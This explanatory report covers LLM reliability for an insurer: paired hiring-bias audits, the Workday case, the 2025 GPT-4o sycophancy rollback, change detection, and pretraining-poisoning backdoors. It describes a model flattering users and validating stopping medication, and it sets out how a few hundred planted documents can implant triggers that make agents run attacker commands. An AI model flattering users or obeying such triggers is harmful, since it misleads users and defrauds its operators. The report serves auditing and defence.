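An audit can show that Lakisha's applications do worse, but not why. The cause may be text from the web, the ratings people gave in post-training, or the insurer's own job description. The insurer can test the job description by rewriting it and running the audit again, but it has no similar way to tell the other two causes apart.

The audit also covers only the signals that the insurer varies. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White names and men with women, as did Gao and colleagues, so neither study tested for bias related to age, disability or names from other groups. Gao and colleagues used entry-level posts and Karvonen and Marks used technology workers, but results for one job may not hold for another. A model that is fair to applicants for trainee claims handler posts may not be fair to applicants for a senior post in fraud investigation.

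The audit also can't detect a criterion that the model applies equally to everyone but that hurts one group more, because both copies of the résumé have the same work history. If the model marks candidates down for gaps in employment, it will mark down both Emily and Lakisha. But such gaps are more common among people who have been seriously ill and women who have taken time off to raise children.

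Selection rates among real applicants, which the four-fifths rule was meant to assess, can reveal this kind of disadvantage. But the insurer may not know its applicants' race or health, and European data-protection law restricts the collection of such facts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Paired audits avoid the problem because they use invented applicants, whose details need no privacy protection.

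### What the employer can do about a gap

Instructions are the cheapest of the controls a customer has, but Karvonen and Marks's results show that they are unreliable on their own.

**Removing names** is also easy and takes away the most direct signal, but others remain. Karvonen and Marks took names off résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges might also differ in prestige, but a correction aimed only at race removed most of the gap, so race was probably the main reason. The insurer should remove names, pronouns and anything else the job doesn't require, then repeat the audit with the remaining signals.

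**Fixed scoring criteria** limit what the model decides. The insurer could ask it only to extract facts, such as years of experience or a professional qualification, and have an ordinary program add up the points. Staff can check each fact against the application. None of these three studies tested such a system, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence. An item such as "communicates well" would let the model's associations affect the score again, and a rule that deducts points for employment gaps would be biased even if the model extracted every date correctly.

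**Human review** of single decisions is a weak safeguard because the bias shows only across many decisions. Reviewers who see only the applicants the model accepted can't correct wrongful rejections, and human recruiters have biases of their own. Reviewers are more useful if they decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's answer or the applicant's name. The insurer can then compare their decisions with the model's by group.

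Changing the model can make a large difference, as the contrast between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini shows. If the audit finds a serious gap, this is the first remedy to try, provided the insurer audits the replacement with its own prompt. The maker's name is a poor guide to a model's bias, since Meta's small Llama 3.1 had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' study, while its larger Llama 3.3 had no significant one.

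Karvonen and Marks found something that worked better than any instruction, but it requires the weights. As a model reads an application, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that represents race inside the model. They did the same for gender. They then adjusted each list of activations, v, while the model was reading:

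v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment puts every applicant at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

Gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In one model, Gemma-3 12B, the acceptance rate in the realistic test rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Closing the gap would not raise the average by that much, so the correction must also have had the unwanted effect of making the model more lenient. An insurer could use the method on a model it runs itself, but only the provider could apply it to a hosted one.

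### Who is answerable

Not knowing what is in the training data is a poor defence for an employer. American discrimination law covers the employer's decisions, whatever tool it used to make them, and it protects White and male applicants too. A model that favours Black or female names is therefore also a legal risk. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

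The main case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software that can compare applicants with a job and recommend or reject them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used it. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, notes that some of the rejections came within hours, and that his résumé listed Morehouse College, which could have revealed his race.

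In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She added, "Employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions, like hiring" (quoted in JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024).

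Mobley had not seen any training data. According to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024), his allegation that the software relied on biased data helped make his claim plausible enough to continue. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate. The remaining claim is that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. This legal theory, called disparate impact, doesn't require proof of intent.

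Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Lin let further claims against Workday proceed in June 2026. One is that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. A paired audit of names would miss such a penalty. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

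Proving a discrimination claim is harder than getting it past the first stage. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored their applications. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others had to hand over doesn't include it. A hearing on whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

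The argument would be harder to make against a provider such as OpenAI if the insurer had built its own screening tool. Lin's reasoning depends on the employer handing over a hiring function, and a provider that rents out a general-purpose model has not agreed to choose anyone's staff. The insurer would write the instructions that determine who gets an interview, so it would be the obvious defendant.

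New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an audit for age or disability. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but notes that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

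The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The developer of such a system must assess its risks, document it, check it for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers that it is in use. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

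An insurer that builds its own screening tool on a hosted model will probably have both sets of duties. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, which the insurer can't do. But for systems developed without training a model, the article applies only to the data used for testing. An insurer that only writes instructions for GPT-6 Astra has a good argument that it falls under this exception, although the courts have yet to rule on this. If the argument succeeds, the insurer won't have to account for OpenAI's training data, but it will have to show that the applications in its own audit were a fair test.

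## When the provider retrains the model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

If the provider retrains the model, the insurer can't assume that its bias audit, accuracy figures or comparison with rival models still hold, because they describe only the version it tested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

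OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication.

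Late on Sunday OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every ChatGPT conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

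### How training came to reward flattery

In post-training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second explanation on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

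Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change also shifts 0.2 of the weight towards approval, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although either change alone would have left the honest answer ahead.

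OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the real weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, and those users seemed to like it.

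The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI says it judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model to get favourable feedback of that kind, so a model that flatters users should do well on the test.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

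OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the effect to be subtle.

### Who received the update

Both of OpenAI's accounts are about GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, calls a custom model. ChatGPT users are therefore the only people certain to have been affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could have included the insurer's own staff if they used it to draft letters to claimants.

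Whether the update could reach products built on OpenAI's paid interface depended on the model name in the customer's software. The name `chatgpt-4o-latest` was meant to give customers whichever version ChatGPT was running at the time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* notes that this model was separate from the other GPT-4o models on the interface. A customer using it could have received the flattering version without changing any code. OpenAI did not mention in either of its accounts whether this happened.

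A customer using a fixed snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, should not have received the update. Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI keeps its snapshots stable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints, meaning models offered at a particular address, and detected no changes. They tracked `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` from June to December 2025, so the result does not cover April.

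The plain name `gpt-4o` points to a dated snapshot, but OpenAI can switch it to a newer one.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Two years earlier, many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study seemed to prove them right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

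The 2.4 percent accuracy should have raised suspicions, because a model that had simply lost the ability to recognise primes would still be right about half the time by guessing yes or no.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, explained the result in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". Neither snapshot did the arithmetic. The March snapshot would list a number's possible factors and then state, without dividing, that none of them worked.

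If a model answers "prime" with probability q whatever the number is, and a share s of the numbers are prime, then

accuracy = s · q + (1 − s)(1 − q)

If the test contains only primes, s is 1 and the accuracy equals q, so the test measures the model's habit of answering "prime". The accuracy is 50 percent for every value of q when the test has equal numbers of primes and composites.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper that August and added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell from 84 to 51 percent, probably because the March snapshot could identify easy composites such as even numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. The critics were therefore right about most of the collapse, but not all of it.

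The study's coding result had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June snapshot put quotation marks around the code. In their revision, the researchers removed the marks and found that the share of working programs had risen between the two snapshots, from about 50 to 70 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and argue that only the behaviour had clearly changed. A change in behaviour can still break a customer's software. If the insurer's claims system expects bare code and gets code in quotation marks, payments stop, even if the code is better than before.

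### What a regression test should contain

The primes show why a regression test, the fixed set of claims the insurer reruns, needs a good number of cases for each possible answer. If the insurer should pay 95 percent of the stored claims, an assistant that answers "pay" every time will score 95 percent. The insurer should also record how often the assistant gives each answer, because a rise in "pay" answers from 60 to 75 percent is a warning even if the overall score hardly moves.

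An organisation's tests should grade the decision and the format separately, so that a stray quotation mark isn't counted as a worse decision. The organisation should also keep the full answers. GPT-4's average reply to questions about prime numbers shrank from 821 characters to about 4, and anyone reading the replies would have seen at once that the model had stopped showing its working.

A total score can hide both improvements and new failures. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 467 visual puzzles. GPT-4's score rose by about 2 percentage points, yet the June snapshot failed some puzzles that the March snapshot had solved. McNemar's test, applied case by case as in the hiring audit, would show whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain.

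OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, but the insurer could build one by storing each of 100 claims in two versions. The versions would differ only in the claims handler's comment, which would be either "This looks genuine to me" or "This looks like fraud to me." A good assistant should usually make the same recommendation for both. If it follows the handler's opinion in 8 pairs before an update and 30 afterwards, the new version is more prone to flattery.

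### Faults that nobody thought to test for

A test set covers only the faults that someone has anticipated, and nobody at OpenAI had anticipated that its models would develop a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI explained in April 2026 that the habit did not lower the models' test scores. The company found it after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" in a check of verbal tics.

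OpenAI could then trace the cause because it had the training records. It compared responses to the same task with and without creature words, and found that the reward for the "Nerdy" style gave higher scores to the versions with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. As creature mentions increased in that style, they increased by nearly the same proportion outside it. OpenAI also searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

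A customer can't trace the cause in this way, but it can detect the effect by counting words. After each change of model, the insurer could list the words whose frequency has risen most. This needs a lot of text. If one answer in 1,000 mentions goblins and the rate rises by 175 percent, as it did in ChatGPT, a test set of 400 answers would probably contain none before the change and one after it. In 10,000 answers from ordinary use, the count would rise from about 10 to about 27. A jump in words about claimants, such as "inconsistent" or "evasive", would be worth investigating.

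### Snapshots and their retirement dates

A dated snapshot protects the insurer from such updates only until its retirement date. After that, a request naming the snapshot returns an error, with no grace period, according to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*.

Model names can confuse even careful customers. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether the shutdown of `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` would also remove the general name `gpt-5-mini`. Switching to the general name might keep the customer's software running, but on a different model that the customer had not tested.

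Moving names get less notice before retirement than dated snapshots. OpenAI gave about three months' notice before retiring `chatgpt-4o-latest` in February 2026. On 8 May 2026 it gave notice that it would retire the equivalent names for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists their shutdown date as 10 August.

Microsoft sets its own timetable for retiring and upgrading the OpenAI models it hosts. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, standard deployments of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud were to retire on 31 March 2026, but automatic upgrades would start on 9 March. An automatic upgrade keeps the assistant running, but this may be worse for the insurer than an error, because claims could go through an untested model for weeks before anyone noticed.

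The insurer should start testing a successor as soon as the notice arrives, and run both versions on the same claims until the old snapshot is shut down. It should also save many of the old snapshot's answers, because it can't generate more afterwards.

A snapshot fixes the weights but not the machines and software that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. At the worst point, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, even though it had access to its own servers. The insurer therefore needs to repeat its regression test from time to time, even when the snapshot's name hasn't changed.

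### Separating a change from randomness

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. The provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines, and the resulting small differences in arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

As in the hiring audit, the insurer can measure this ordinary variation. It runs its test set twice on the same snapshot in the same week. Suppose the assistant's recommendations differ between the two runs on 16 of 400 claims, or 4 percent. A month later, the insurer compares a new run with the first one and finds 44 differences, or 11 percent. The increase is 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points, so the model or something around it has probably changed.

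This works for short answers such as "pay" or "refer", but not for summaries and letters, because two runs rarely produce identical text even when nothing has changed.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a solution for longer text. Their method tests whether two collections of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. The insurer would use it as follows:

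1. Choose about 25 prompts typical of its work.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt and store them as the reference. Later, collect ten more to each with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
4. Average the counts for pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and mixed pairs.
5. Calculate the distance D from the three averages.

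D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new)

If the model hasn't changed, a mixed pair should be about as similar as any other pair, and D should be close to zero. Suppose old answers match each other at 12 positions on average, new answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

To test whether a D of 6 is larger than chance would produce, the insurer mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups, and calculates D again. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.003. The insurer needs neither log-probabilities nor a judgement about which answers are good.

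In trials, the researchers altered models with downloadable weights in known ways. They compressed some to run more cheaply, which is called quantization, and added a hidden statistical mark to the output of others. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time, but it was much less effective at detecting a mild form of compression. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. The effects of training had spread beyond the training material, as they had with the goblins.

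The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights, both at full precision and in a common compressed form, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 endpoints. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per endpoint, they would expect about 0.3 false alarms among the 31.

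Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Amazon also failed several tests. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed them all. Liang co-founded Together.ai. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and states that the company did not see the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test doesn't mean that the answers are worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The Llama tests also used public weights as a reference, and OpenAI's customers don't have its weights. The insurer would have to compare against its own stored answers instead. It could then show that a model had changed since March, but not that the March version was the one OpenAI had advertised.

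The method is of little use when the provider announces a switch to a successor, because a different model would almost always fail the method's test. Only the regression test can show whether the successor handles claims as well as the old model did.

### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of a model priced like GPT-4.1 would cost $146 a year with Model Equality Testing and 14 cents with their own method. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average log-probabilities of the likely tokens with earlier averages. On deliberately small alterations, it scored an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing.

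The researchers used it to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. At the average rate, they would have flagged about six changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they flagged none. They flagged one in Microsoft's version of GPT-4o. Among the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so most of the 37 suspected changes remain unconfirmed.

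Customers can't use this method on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without them by looking for short prompts that get more than one answer at a temperature of zero, which means that two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. A tiny change in the weights will usually break the tie, and the model will then give the same answer every time.

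The researchers first record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. If a prompt's tie is still perfect, its three answers will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. If all five ties are still perfect, this will happen for every prompt at once in only about one check in 1,000.

In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints appeared to change. Together's public log confirmed one case, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. It would probably fail on GPT-6 Astra for the same reason. The study also left out expensive models, so it is better evidence about cheap hosting companies than about the leading providers.

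### When a reseller supplies a different model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The risk is greatest with intermediaries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions on both a mathematics test and a science test. Passing Model Equality Testing would not prove a reseller honest, because it covers only the prompts the auditor sent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheaper test for the same kind of service.

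A dishonest seller could recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid query patterns that reveal the audit. The method compares the service with an authentic copy on the auditor's own machine, so it works only for models with downloadable weights. An insurer that buys GPT-6 Astra through a reseller could instead buy a few hundred answers directly from OpenAI and compare them with the reseller's. It should use prompts that resemble its daily claims work, because a seller could easily spot repeated requests containing only the letter "x".

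## Planted documents that ordinary testing does not find

Comparing a model's new answers with its old ones can reveal a change, but not a fault that the model has had since its release. One such fault is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, known as the trigger. An outsider could create a backdoor without access to the provider's systems, by publishing documents that the provider later collects as training data. If a fraudster had done this to the model behind the insurer's claims assistant, the assistant might handle ordinary claims correctly but approve any claim that contained the trigger.

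### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or roughly 7.5 billion English words. Few attackers could write that much and get it onto the web unnoticed.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the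 model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

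With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The backdoor was no weaker in the largest model, even though the planted share was about 22 times smaller.

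The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. For Llama, this held even when they increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another may be that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so further training on that text does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

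### Larger models, worse behaviour and later training

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is a nuisance, but far less serious than one that makes it pay false claims. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing flawed code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team also measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, whereas a hosted model goes through post-training before customers can use it. In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

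In 2026 two groups tested what planted behaviour survives post-training, and found opposite effects of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 percent was planted, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted data was meant to make the models run a command of the attacker's choice when they saw a trigger. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-weight model.

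Post-training left the backdoor almost intact. Its success rate in the largest model was 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the final rate was only 10.5 percent. These rates count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works, so a fraudster with a single claim to submit would succeed less often.

At 0.1 percent, the planted text came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, and their largest model still ran the command some of the time. That is close to the amount in the 2025 experiment, and the behaviour was much more harmful, though the result comes from a single training run. The two studies are not fully independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both.

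Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, that needed no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The trigger may explain the difference between the studies. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, so training has many chances to change it, but clean training data may never activate a backdoor.

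All of these models were much smaller than the leading hosted ones. The studies give the insurer good reason not to rely on post-training to remove a backdoor, but they don't show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a harmful one in GPT-6 Astra.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the insurer runs 3,000 past claims through its assistant and finds no wrongful payments. If the assistant fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

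(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A useful approximation is 3/n, so after testing 3,000 claims the insurer can be fairly confident that the assistant wrongly pays fewer than one claim in 1,000, as long as future claims resemble those tested.

A backdoor breaks that condition. If a share t of the claims contain the trigger, and the assistant wrongly pays a share f of those, the failure rate from the backdoor is t × f. None of the 3,000 past claims contained the trigger, so t was zero and the test would have found no failures even if f were 100 percent. After the test, the fraudster decides how often the trigger appears, so a failure limit of 0.1 percent on honest claims does not apply to the ten claims the fraudster sends next month.

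Adding more tests hardly helps. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 8 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 22,000 years. Testing phrases close to the trigger may not help either, because Souly and colleagues found that their models usually behaved normally when given a phrase that merely resembled it.

An ordinary-looking trigger is more dangerous but easier to find by chance. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, file paths containing a company's name set off the backdoor even when those exact paths had never appeared in the planted text. The insurer should therefore test with complete, realistic files that include its company name, folder names and document templates, because tidied-up summaries of claims might leave the trigger out.

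Ordinary capability tests do not reveal planted documents. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks when trained with the planted text and 58.3 percent when trained without it. The poisoned agents also never ran the attacker's command on a set of ordinary requests.

Some researchers look for the trigger directly, for example by letting the model write freely in the hope that it recites some of the planted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports trying this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

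*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a more promising method, which feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, whereas repeating the same prompt worked in only one of 120 cases. The method needs only the model's answers, so a customer could try it on a hosted model. But the researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to expose than backdoors planted through a few hundred documents in pretraining. The method also missed the backdoor in one of the six models, so a clean result wouldn't prove that the insurer's assistant has none.

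The insurer can still limit the damage a trigger could cause. An ordinary program can enforce payment limits, and staff can decide a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's recommendations. Asking another provider's model to check large payments would help less than it seems, because both providers may have collected the same planted documents from the web.

### Models with open training data

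Anyone can search the training data of a few models. The best known are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of these models with everything the model was trained on. For OLMo 2 32B, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

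The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, judged by their length and the rarity of their words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Then it ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. The researchers sorted the training data in advance, so the tool processes a typical answer in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data.

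With such a tool, the insurer could find which documents contain a suspicious sentence about burglaries in a certain town. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the model to write the sentence. The tool also misses documents that make the same claim in other words.

Apertus is a Swiss family of models whose EU summary earned some of the highest grades. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers filtered the post-training data by licence and used a training method that limits how much text the model memorises. This protects the people who wrote the text, but it also makes Apertus less likely to complete an exam question when given only part of it. A customer checking for contamination should therefore search the data instead of questioning the model.

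Open data also lets researchers measure how well filters work. Graf and colleagues simulated planted text in a sample of archived web pages and applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training collection. After text extraction, only 5.5 percent of the affected pages got through. An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive would therefore have to plant roughly eighteen times as many, which may not be enough to stop them.

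Open data is much more useful for investigating a backdoor than for discovering one. If a strange phrase in a claim made the assistant misbehave, the insurer could search the training data for that phrase, and finding it in 250 unusual documents would be strong evidence of a backdoor. Without the phrase, the insurer would be looking for 250 documents among OLMo 2's 3.2 billion, or one in nearly 13 million.

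### Counting test questions in web crawls

Contamination is easier to find than a backdoor because the auditor already has the text to search for. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for benchmark questions. They take every 50-character stretch that starts at a new word in a question, and call the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of these stretches appear in the collection.

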